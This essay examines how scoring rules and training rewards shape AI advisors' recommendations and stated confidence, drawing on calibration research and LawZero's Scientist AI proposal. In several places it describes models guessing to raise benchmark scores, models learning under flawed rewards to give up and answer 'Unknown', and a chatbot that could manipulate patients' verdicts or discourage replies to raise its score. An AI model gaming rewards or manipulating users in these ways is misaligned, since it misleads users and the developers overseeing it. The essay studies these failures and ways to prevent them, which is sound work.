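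Outside the laboratory, a company also has to collect the second rating, after the user has seen the outcome. *Who's in Charge?* reports that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot to partners, relatives or people they were dating later came back and told it things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and think the true figure is probably higher. A user who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation, which leaves only the rating they gave before they knew the outcome.

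## Can one score reward both the best action and an honest probability?

An advisor can state the odds when it makes a recommendation. It might tell the athlete to have the operation and say that it has a 70% chance of bringing full recovery and a 30% chance of making things worse. Six months later, a developer scores the forecast against the medical record. Nobody has to rate the advice, and because the athlete follows it, nobody has to assign treatments at random.

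### The pull towards predictable treatments

For forecasts of this kind, Chen and colleagues use the quadratic score. If the advisor gives each outcome k the probability q(k), and outcome j happens, then

score = 2q(j) − sum over all outcomes k of q(k)²

This is 1 minus the squared gaps between forecast and result, added up over all the outcomes, so higher scores are better. The rule is strictly proper. Whichever treatment the advisor recommends, it does best to forecast that treatment's results honestly, and its expected score is then the sum of the squared probabilities:

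operation: 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58

exercise: 0.10² + 0.85² + 0.05² = 0.735

So the advisor recommends exercise to everyone, which suits the office worker, but the athlete loses 26 points of expected utility. In a decision market, an expert who wanted to steer the choice had to misstate the forecast for some action, but this advisor forecasts only the treatment it recommends, and every probability it states is true.

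Exercise scores well because 85% of the patients who try it end up with the same result, and the score doesn't depend on how good that result is. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme example in which the best action has several equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to turn out badly. An advisor who recommended a back treatment that made every patient worse would get a score of 1, the highest possible.

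Adding the patient's utility to the score produces the right advice for some patients but not all. With utility on a scale from 0 to 1, the athlete's advisor would expect 0.70 + 0.58 = 1.28 for recommending the operation and 0.44 + 0.735 = 1.175 for exercise, and would correctly recommend the operation. The office worker would also get the right advice. But a patient who values a partial recovery at 60 out of 100 would not. The operation is worth 70 to this patient and exercise 61, yet the advisor expects only 1.28 for recommending the operation and 1.345 for exercise. Everyone who values a partial recovery at between about 52 and 71 gets the wrong advice. Counting utility ten times as heavily shrinks that range to between 69 and 71, but no finite weight eliminates it.

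### When the score agrees with the patient

Chen and colleagues worked out when a score can lead an advisor to recommend the best action, if the client always follows the advice. Under any proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function G of the probabilities, such as the U-shaped curve for the Brier score. The advisor will recommend the action whose probabilities give the highest G, so the advice is right only if that is also the action the client prefers.

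They prove that, apart from a technical condition at the edges, a suitable score exists if and only if some convex function ranks the possible forecasts as the client does. Given such a function, the tangent recipe turns it into a score. The converse holds because the best expected scores under any scoring rule form a convex function. If no convex function matches the client's ranking, then for some pair of actions the advisor does at least as well by recommending the worse one.

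When the only outcomes are success and failure, for example, the quadratic score gives an honest advisor p² + (1 − p)² on average, where p is the chance of success. This is highest when p is close to 0 or 1, so an advisor who wants the best score will recommend a treatment with a 10% chance of success, which earns 0.82, over one with a 70% chance, which earns 0.58.

A convex curve that keeps rising removes the problem. The simplest is G(p) = p², for which the tangent recipe gives

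score if the treatment succeeds = 1 − (1 − q)²

score if it fails = −q²

where q is the stated chance of success. This is one point for success, minus the ordinary Brier penalty. The advisor now expects 0.49 from the treatment with a 70% chance and 0.01 from the one with a 10% chance. Since the curve bends everywhere, an honest forecast is also the only one with the best expected score. So with two outcomes, one score can reward both the best action and an honest probability.

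Most clients meet the condition because their expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probabilities, and a straight line counts as convex. The score that this line produces is a payment in proportion to utility. A football fan who would rather watch an even match than one whose result is certain does not meet the condition, because the fan's curve is higher in the middle than at both ends, and a convex curve can't have that shape.

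The advisor doesn't need to know the client's preferences, only the score, but whoever designs the score has to build those preferences into it.

### One honest number

The two aims conflict in the back pain case, which has three outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a client who maximizes expected utility and an advisor who recommends one action and forecasts its result. They prove that a score that never favours a worse recommendation can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the forecast, the expected utility of the recommended action.

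A patient who values a partial recovery at about 71 shows why. The two treatments are equally good for this patient, but suppose an honest advisor expects a higher score for exercise, as under the quadratic rule. If the operation became very slightly safer, it would be the better treatment, but the advisor would still recommend exercise because such a small change can't make up the difference in score. The only way to prevent this is to give an honest advisor the same expected score for any two forecasts with the same expected utility. The curve G must then be flat between those forecasts, so the advisor expects the same score from reporting either one.

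Suppose an advisor correctly tells the office worker to exercise but misstates the odds:

| | Full recovery | Partial recovery | Worse off | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds of exercise | 10% | 85% | 5% | 82.25 |
| False forecast | 78% | 5% | 17% | 82.25 |

If a score always secures the right recommendation, it cannot make the false forecast score worse on average than the true one. An office worker who believed the false forecast would expect to recover fully and would think the risk of harm was more than three times as high as it is.

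This agrees with Chen and colleagues, who show that a score can elicit both the best action and an honest forecast if a strictly convex function, one that curves everywhere, ranks forecasts as the client does. With two outcomes, such a function exists for a client who maximizes expected utility. If success is worth 100 and failure 0, an expected utility of 70 can only mean a 70% chance of success, so two different forecasts never tie. With three or more outcomes, many different forecasts tie, and the function has to be straight between them, so it can't be strictly convex.

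The advisor can still be rewarded for stating the expected utility itself. Let m be the expected utility it reports and y the utility the patient ends up with, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One suitable score is

score = 2my − m²

If the true expected utility is u, the advisor expects a score of 2mu − m², which equals u² − (m − u)². This is highest when m equals u, so an honest advisor expects u², which rises with the patient's expected utility. The athlete's advisor expects 0.49 for the operation and 0.19 for exercise, while the office worker's advisor expects 0.49 for the operation and 0.68 for exercise. When the only possible utilities are 0 and 1, this score is again one point for success minus the Brier penalty.

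Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret scores like this as selling the advisor shares in the client's project. Each share pays the client's final utility, and the price starts at zero and rises as the advisor buys more. The advisor stops buying when the next share costs as much as the advisor expects it to pay, so the number of shares bought reveals the expected utility.

In general, their analysis also rules out selling shares short, which would let an expert profit from the client's failure, and this holds even when the client consults several experts. As a result, the client can't pay experts according to how far their information changes the forecast, as prediction markets do. Suppose an expert could discover either of two facts, and both lead to the same expected utility once the client acts on them. The expert must then expect the same payment for reporting either fact, even if one makes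 the client change plans and the other changes nothing.

A client who always follows the advice can therefore get the best action, but only one honest number about its result. The client can get honest forecasts for every action by choosing among them at random instead.

The conflict disappears when the action doesn't affect what the advisor is forecasting, as with umbrellas and rain. A grader can give the 70% rain forecast a Brier score and separately score the recommendation by how useful the umbrella was in the weather that followed. Della Penna proposes scoring recommendations this way, using an outcome that people can observe whether or not the client follows the advice.

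### Answers as actions

Developers face the same problem when they train language models to answer questions and state their confidence. The answer is the action, a correct answer is the good outcome, and the stated confidence is the forecast probability of that outcome.

A common training reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, the model's expected reward for giving it is p, whatever confidence it states. Saying "I don't know" earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being correct has a higher expected reward. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best policy under such grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

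They illustrate this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A developer choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore pick o4-mini, the model that guesses. Of ten influential evaluations they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was very small.

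One remedy, long familiar from school exams, is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining costs nothing, then answering pays when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it. When they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025, all four averaged below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

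They also tested a simple safeguard against errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On questions that didn't mention a penalty, this lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But with a point deducted for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

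With a single penalty for wrong answers, a model's choice of whether to answer shows only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. Stating a probability is like making that choice for every possible penalty at once. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that averaging the results over all thresholds gives a reward under which a model cannot gain by making deliberate errors or stating false confidence. If each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the average is the score that came from the curve p², which is one point if the answer is correct, minus the Brier penalty.

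### Answering wrongly on purpose

It matters how a developer combines correctness with calibration. An honest model expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p), so its expected reward is easy to work out for each combination:

| Chance that the best answer is correct (p) | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only: p | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Brier only: −p(1 − p) | 0 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0 |
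| Correctness plus Brier: p² | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Correctness plus double Brier: 2p² − p | 0 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |

Under the Brier score alone, a model that gives an answer sure to be wrong and states 0% confidence scores as well as one that gives an answer sure to be right and states 100%. A patient may have no treatment that is sure to fail, but a model can answer any question with gibberish, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score of 0. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of being correct, stated with 70% confidence, has a lower expected reward of −0.21.

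Adding one point for correctness makes the expected reward rise from 0 to 1 as the chance of being correct increases, so a better answer always has a higher expected reward. This no longer holds for hard questions if the Brier penalty is doubled. When a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct, an honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.12, while gibberish gets 0. Gibberish has the higher expected reward whenever the chance is below 50%.

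Tan and colleagues give a simple test for any proper reward that rises with confidence when the answer is correct and falls with confidence when it is wrong. As the stated confidence approaches zero, a correct answer must score at least as much as a wrong one. If the reward is correctness minus k times the Brier penalty, a correct answer at zero confidence scores 1 − k and a wrong one scores 0, so k can be at most 1.

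A reward that adds the log score to correctness fails the test, because it gives an enormous penalty to a correct answer stated with almost no confidence. Giving up then earns a higher reward on average whenever the chance of being correct is below about 65%. Developers can prevent this by giving the log score less weight and keeping the stated confidence slightly away from 0% and 100%.

### Training for correctness and calibration

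In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward that combines correctness and the Brier score, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They proved that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and honestly states the probability that it is correct. The same holds for other proper scores with bounded penalties, if correctness has enough weight in the reward.

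The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with a modified version of GRPO. They used questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with others. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They also trained a copy of the model on correctness alone.

| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Average accuracy on six other datasets | Average calibration error on six other datasets |
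|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The extra reward reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed to be certain would have an error of 0.37. For separate models trained on mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% with the extra reward and 72.9% without it.

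The reward improved calibration more than the written uncertainty analysis did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Even when told to skip that analysis, the RLCR model had an error of only 0.09.

The RLCR model does worse on unfamiliar questions, where its average calibration error of 0.21 is about half the base model's but still large for someone who wants to rely on its stated confidence. On some datasets, it also gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so its probabilities for different answers to the same question added up to more than 100%.

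Tan and colleagues tested whether models really learn to give up when a reward makes that profitable. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on four datasets, using an optimizer without the division by the standard deviation that distorts forecasts in standard GRPO. Two of the datasets were HotpotQA-Modified, which also has missing paragraphs, and a collection of mathematics problems called BigMath. The third, DeepMath, contains more challenging mathematics. These are the shares of questions the model answered correctly after training:

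| Training reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |

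A model trained on the Brier score alone lost the ability to answer correctly, or at least stopped doing so. Its accuracy fell to almost zero even on the easy BigMath questions, 95% of which the model trained only on correctness got right. By the end of training, models with unsafe rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Doubling the Brier penalty had a more selective effect. On HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if giving up improves the score only when the model is probably wrong. Accuracy hardly changed on the fourth dataset, the unmodified HotpotQA. A developer could easily miss this kind of failure, because a model's overall accuracy can rise during training even while it gives up on hard questions.

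The arithmetic doesn't predict every result. The double penalty did almost no damage on hard BigMath questions, even though the model usually got them wrong. On DeepMath, it reduced accuracy to almost zero even on easy questions, which the correctness-only model got right 53% of the time. Models are usually less accurate early in training, so giving up on those questions may have earned more reward than trying at first, and a model that has stopped trying gets no reward for improving. That would not explain the BigMath result, and the researchers leave open exactly when models learn to give up. A reward with this flaw creates a risk, but a developer can't assume that training will reveal the flaw.

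### Questions with an answer key

All these rewards depend on an answer key. A developer can use the key to grade any answer the model gives, including sixteen different attempts at the same question. The key also applies to everyone who asks, so the correct answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is the same for an athlete and an office worker.

The method can extend to some medical questions. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list three possible diagnoses for a patient and give a probability for each. They rewarded it for the number of correct diagnoses, minus the average Brier penalty. The model averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per list, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give one diagnosis. Its first choice was correct in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-diagnosis model. A diagnosis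 counted as correct if it was in the dataset's list of plausible conditions for that patient. Such a list can show that a patient may have tuberculosis, but not which treatment the patient would prefer.

In other tasks a correct answer exists but the developer sees only whether the chosen one was correct. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of sending a message to one department of an organization, which shows whether that department was the right one but not which other would have been. The paper describes a training method for such cases. The model gives a probability to every department, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and receives

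reward = (1 if the choice was correct, otherwise 0) − probability given to that choice

On average, this moves the model in the same direction as training on the Brier score for all the departments, but at half the speed. The optimizer's formula divides each adjustment by the probability of the choice, just as a decision market that chooses at random divides its payments. The drawback of choosing at random is that some messages go to departments that are probably wrong by the model's estimate.

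The back-pain case has no answer key of either kind. A developer could invent one by counting a recommendation as correct if the patient recovers fully, and then use correctness plus Brier. With an honest probability, the expected score would be 0.49 for the operation and 0.01 for exercise. If the developer instead counted every outcome except getting worse as correct, the expected scores would be 0.49 for the operation and 0.95² = 0.90 for exercise. Either way the advisor would state an honest probability, but, as with a thumbs-up, one of the two patients would get the wrong treatment.

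Even when a question has an answer key, a developer has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that this depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Tan and colleagues studied only answers that are completely right or completely wrong, and left partial credit to future work. A partial recovery should earn partial credit, 40 points for the athlete and 85 for the office worker.

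## What must an AI advisor state for the guarantee to return?

Only the patient knows whether a partial recovery is worth 40 or 85, so one proposal is to keep utilities out of the advisor's score. The advisor states probabilities, a grader scores them against what happens, and the patient supplies the utilities. The athlete and the office worker can each use the odds for both back treatments to work out which one suits them, without telling the advisor anything.

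Whether honesty is then the advisor's best policy depends on what the probabilities are about.

### Events the decision does not affect

The guarantee returns in full when the user's decision has no effect on the event. Suppose a shopkeeper by a river would lose 100 if it floods tonight, and can prevent the loss by moving the stock upstairs at a cost of 20. If the chance of a flood is p, leaving the stock downstairs costs 100p on average, so moving it pays when

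100p > 20, or p > 0.2

A neighbour who would pay 80 to move should do so only if the chance is above 80%. At a forecast of 70%, the shopkeeper should move but the neighbour shouldn't, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what either of them keeps in the shop. Their decisions don't affect whether the river rises, so a grader can score the forecast every night.

A grader could also assume that the shopkeeper takes the best action according to the forecast, and score the forecast by the resulting loss. Dawid and Musio show that almost any decision problem produces a proper scoring rule this way. A false forecast can't improve the forecaster's expected score, because it can't lead to a better decision than an honest one. But with a single shopkeeper the rule isn't strictly proper, since forecasts of 21% and 99% lead to the same decision and so get the same score.

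Averaging over users with different thresholds removes these ties. Suppose there are many shopkeepers, each with 100 at risk, and their moving costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the forecast is q, a share q of them move their stock, at an average cost of 50q. Spread over all the shopkeepers, that comes to 50q² each. If the river floods, the others lose 100 each as well:

average loss if there is no flood = 50q²

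average loss if there is a flood = 50q² + 100(1 − q) = 50(1 − q)² + 50

Both losses are 50 times the Brier penalty, plus an extra 50 in a flood. Moving would cost the average shopkeeper that extra 50 even with a perfect forecast, so the forecaster can't change it. The Brier score is therefore proportional to how much these users lose because the forecast was imperfect.

The same sum shows which shopkeepers lose money when the forecaster misstates a probability. If the forecaster believes 70% and says 90%, only the fifth of shopkeepers with thresholds between those numbers act differently. They pay between 70 and 90 to avoid an expected loss of 70, so they waste 10 on average. Averaged over all the shopkeepers, the waste is 2, or 50 × 0.2².

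Mark Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) proved that essentially every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is an average of this kind. The rules differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold t by 1/[t(1 − t)], which is about 250 times as much at 0.1% as at 50%. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which users' mistakes matter most. The Brier score, for example, only lightly penalizes forecast errors that would mislead a dam operator who should act on a 0.1% risk. But the honest report is the best one under every strictly proper rule, so users with different thresholds can get it without agreeing on the weights.

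Some medical questions are close to this case, such as whether someone considering a hip replacement will live long enough to benefit from it, but most questions about treatment are not.

### Forecasts for each treatment

The back patient wants to know the odds after the operation and after exercise, but will test only one of them. An ordinary proper score encourages honest forecasts for every treatment only if every treatment has some chance of being chosen. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) offers a way to choose the best treatment every time, using two or more competing predictors.

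Each predictor gives a forecast for every treatment. The patient takes the treatment with the most attractive forecast from any predictor. Once the result is known, the predictors receive scores that add up to zero. With two predictors, A and B, the rule is

score of A = proper score of A's forecast for the chosen treatment − proper score of B's forecast for it

A lone advisor could gain by steering the athlete towards exercise, because its results are easier to predict. With two predictors, each scored by subtracting the other's score from their own, a more predictable treatment raises both scores equally, so the gain cancels. Suppose A falsely claims that the operation succeeds 5% of the time, while B truthfully says 70%. The athlete follows the more favourable forecast and has the operation, and A scores worse than B by an average of 0.65², or about 0.42. If both claim 5%, the athlete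 exercises and they tie, but either could then gain 0.42 by switching to the truth.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports where no predictor can do better by changing only its own), the user takes the best action and every predictor is honest about it. Predictors never gain by lying about the other actions, though small lies may go unpenalized. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. That condition matters for the proposal because a score that treats all outcomes alike contains nobody's utilities. A user who wants strict honesty about several actions can still choose at random, but only needs to include actions that he or she would be willing to take.

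The proofs assume that all the predictors know the same things. Suppose predictors A and B both know that one drug works for 60% of patients. Only A has seen a trial in which a second drug worked for 40%, and B thinks it works for 10%. If A is honest, the patient takes the first drug and the predictors tie. If A claims that the second drug works for 61%, the patient takes that one and has a 40% chance of it working instead of 60%. A's forecast is then wrong by 21 percentage points and B's by 30, so A wins by 0.30² − 0.21², or about 0.046. Competition has removed the reward for steering people to the option that is easiest to predict, but a predictor can still gain by exploiting what its rival doesn't know.

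Two copies of one AI model come closer to having the same knowledge than two human experts do. Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user. The training deliberately let the networks learn from their influence on the user's choice. With an ordinary score, they became more accurate about whichever action the user took but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the user's utility stopped rising early. With the zero-sum score, accuracy improved on both measures and utility kept rising. This also held when the training made the two competing forecasts differ by switching off random parts of the network for each. Hudson describes the setting as a toy and leaves realistic tests and the theory of unequal knowledge to later work.

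Adding a proper score to the user's utility led to the wrong advice for some patients whose treatments were close in value. Boeken and colleagues show that this can still work for a single advisor if the designer knows that the actions' expected utilities differ by more than some minimum and keeps the forecasting bonus below that minimum. The athlete's treatments are 26 points apart, so a bonus of at most 25 points can never make it worthwhile for the advisor to steer the athlete to exercise, but it still rewards honest odds for the operation. However, the score then depends on the athlete's utilities again, and it doesn't reward honesty about exercise.

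### Forecasts of the user's own verdict

An advisor could instead forecast the patient's opinion, for example by giving a 70% chance that in six months the patient will be glad to have had the operation. A company can then ask the patient and use the Brier formula to score the forecast against the answer. This looks attractive because patients apply their own standards and nobody has to measure a utility.

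It is still a conditional forecast, so it needs randomization, competition or some other device to keep the advisor honest about both treatments. Its value also depends on the quality of the verdict it predicts. If the athlete will report being glad after any result except a worse back, the honest forecast is higher for exercise, at 95%, and an athlete who picks the higher number will choose the wrong treatment. An audit would still find the advisor perfectly calibrated. If outcome bias affects the verdict, an accurate forecast will include that bias.

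The advisor may also be able to change the verdict. A chatbot that forecasts that a patient will be glad can make the forecast come true by sending encouraging messages in the week before the survey, without helping the patient's back. And if the company scores only the patients who reply, the advisor can raise its score by discouraging replies from patients whose answers would lower it.

Still, forecasting a verdict is safer than using it to reward recommendations. The athlete can see that the 95% is a forecast of being glad and can set it aside. When a recommendation is trained on such verdicts, the standard is built in where the athlete can't see it.

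### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change an outcome even when the user has no decision left to make. Suppose patients stick to an exercise programme better when they expect it to work, and the chance that a patient improves is 30% plus half the chance the advisor states. If the advisor says 60%, the chance becomes 30% + 30% = 60%, so the forecast is right. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a forecast a fixed point and show that the report with the best expected score generally isn't one.

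The expected Brier penalty for a report q was q² − 2pq + p. Putting 0.3 + 0.5q in place of p gives

expected penalty = 0.3 − 0.1q

The honest forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24. The advisor gets its lowest expected penalty, 0.20, by claiming 100%, even though it knows that only 80% of patients will then improve.

More patients improve in this example only because the forecast is about improvement. If it were about relapse, and it discouraged patients in the same way, the same score would reward an advisor for telling them that relapse was certain, because advisors score better when the result is more predictable. The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the result. If the chance of improving is 48% plus a fifth of the forecast, the honest report is still 60% and the best-scoring one is about 63%.

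For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes. A curve that bends very sharply relative to its slope does this. Applying the tangent recipe to the curve e^(kq), with the chance again 30% plus half the forecast, makes the best report 60% plus 1/k, which is 70% when k is 10 and 61% when k is 100. But the score then weights users very unevenly. With k at 100, it gives over 20,000 times as much weight to users with a threshold of 60% as to those with a threshold of 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no rule can do this in general for more than two outcomes, which rules out using this approach for a forecast that also includes partial recovery. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise finds that proper rules can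 reward manipulating a yes-or-no event, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this.

Sometimes no forecast can be right, because the forecast changes the outcome. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. If the government does this whenever the forecast probability of a rise is above 50%, and distancing always works, every forecast turns out wrong. Forecasting cases separately with and without distancing solves this problem, since each of those forecasts has a right answer. But this works only if the forecast affects the outcome through the action alone. A patient's hopes can affect how well exercise works even after the patient has chosen it, so the patient's chance of benefiting from exercise may still depend on what the advisor says.

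### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Some forecasters can't change the event they forecast but care about what the listener does. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* describes a company that asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product before it pays for the research. The division head may gain influence if the project goes ahead.

Suppose the company funds the project if the stated chance of high demand is at least 50%. The division head believes the chance is 40%, and funding is worth 0.10 to them on the Brier scale. Saying 50% raises their expected penalty by only 0.01, so they exaggerate. The company can fix this by deducting 0.10 from the division head's payment whenever it funds the project. Boutilier proves that every proper payment for such an expert equals an ordinary proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision.

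The company has to know how much approval is worth to the division head. If it deducts 0.10 when approval is worth 0.11, the division head still gains 0.01 from approval. They will then exaggerate only when their belief is within ten percentage points of the threshold, because they would lose more than 0.01 by exaggerating further. A wrong decision harms the company least in these cases. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind, which are tighter when the scoring curve bends sharply near the relevant thresholds.

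A developer could treat a commission on surgery bookings the same way, by deducting it from the advisor's reward. A goal a model picked up in training is harder to handle, because the developer may not know it exists.

### A predictor trained without a stake

The methods described so far adjust the rewards of a forecaster that pursues reward. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead propose training a system that has no stake in the effects of its answers. Their design, Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The central part of the design is a predictor that takes a statement, such as one about rain in Montreal on a given day, and returns the probability that the statement is true.

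The predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Each record is either an established fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a report that somebody said something. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the data includes the fact that the page made the claim. Training pushes the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the records and a broad set of starting assumptions. This is meant to stop it from imitating what people say or telling users what they want to hear.

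The most important rule is that no training signal may depend on the effects of the predictor's own answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. The rule also forbids developers from releasing several versions of a model and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that would favour versions that make their forecasts come true. Developers may add the observed results to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

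In the exercise example, an advisor trained this way would gain nothing by claiming 100%. Users can still ask it what would happen if it announced 60%. A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, looks for a forecast that would remain accurate after its release. There may be more than one, as with the famous analyst, whose forecast would be accurate whether it said the bank was safe or failing. The scaffold must then choose by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

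The scaffold also withholds forecasts that are too dangerous to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

The safety argument concerns predictors that would cause a serious harm despite these checks. Bengio and colleagues prove that

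chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. For example, a chatbot might damage the mental health of 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 risky messages to each of them. If each of these 10,000 mistakes were made by 1% of predictors, independently of the others, the share making them all would be 1 in 10^20,000. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects.

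The proof takes only a few lines once C is assumed to be limited, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on the size of the two numbers, and nobody can compute either of them directly. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% figure and the assumption of independence are only illustrative. Independence is doubtful in practice, since a single false belief, such as that reassurance never hurts anyone, could produce thousands of these mistakes at once. Hudson points out that a model trained only on historical data might still learn to steer events once its forecasts can influence them. Removing the reward for steering removes one cause of it but doesn't show that steering won't occur.

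Bengio and colleagues state other limits. The argument for accuracy applies as data and computing power grow, and relies on informal assumptions about how the predictor will interpret language. The safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors interacting. The predictor may also have knowledge that it can't put into words. They describe what sorting the records must achieve but give no finished method. People must also specify which events count as harmful.

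### Whether probabilities leave values to the user

Philosophers of science argued about this division of labour in the 1950s. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the fact that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. Before accepting one, a scientist must therefore decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

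Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, not accept or reject them, and leave decisions to the people who act. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of evidence for its safety suits both uses, just as no single standard suits both the athlete and the office worker.

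Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that settling on a probability of 70% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, which again requires a value judgement. One can object that a person may hold a degree of belief without accepting any claim about it. But an AI advisor still has to stop searching and state a number, and somebody has to decide when that number is good enough.

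The shopkeeper example shows how much depends on that decision. An error of five percentage points in the forecast costs the shopkeepers 50 × 0.05², or 0.125 each on average. If the forecaster instead believes 70% and just tells everyone to move their stock, the 30% of shopkeepers with higher thresholds waste 15 each on average. Averaged over the whole group, that is 4.5, or 36 times as much. Rudner's point holds, but in a case like this, stating the probability passes most of the value judgement to the users. Less of it passes when the risk is small and the stakes are huge, because whether a dam's chance of failing is 0.05% or 0.2% may determine what users should do.

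Choosing which outcomes to forecast also involves a value judgement. The advisor could tell the office worker only that the chance of full recovery is 70% after the operation and 10% after exercise, which makes the operation look far better. It could tell the athlete only that the chance of ending up worse is 30% after the operation and 5% after exercise, which favours exercise. The advisor would be reporting its probabilities honestly and would earn the best expected score, but each patient would probably choose the wrong treatment.

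Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, study this problem with the example of a manager who can keep an old software system or install a new one:

| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's utility | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 | |
| Old system | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| New system | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

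When the forecast covers all four outcomes, the manager keeps the old system. Suppose instead that it covers only success and failure, with a 70% chance of success for the old system and 75% for the new one. If the manager assumes that the two kinds of success are equally likely, and likewise the two kinds of failure, the expected utilities become 7.40 for the old system and 7.75 for the new one, and the manager installs the new system.

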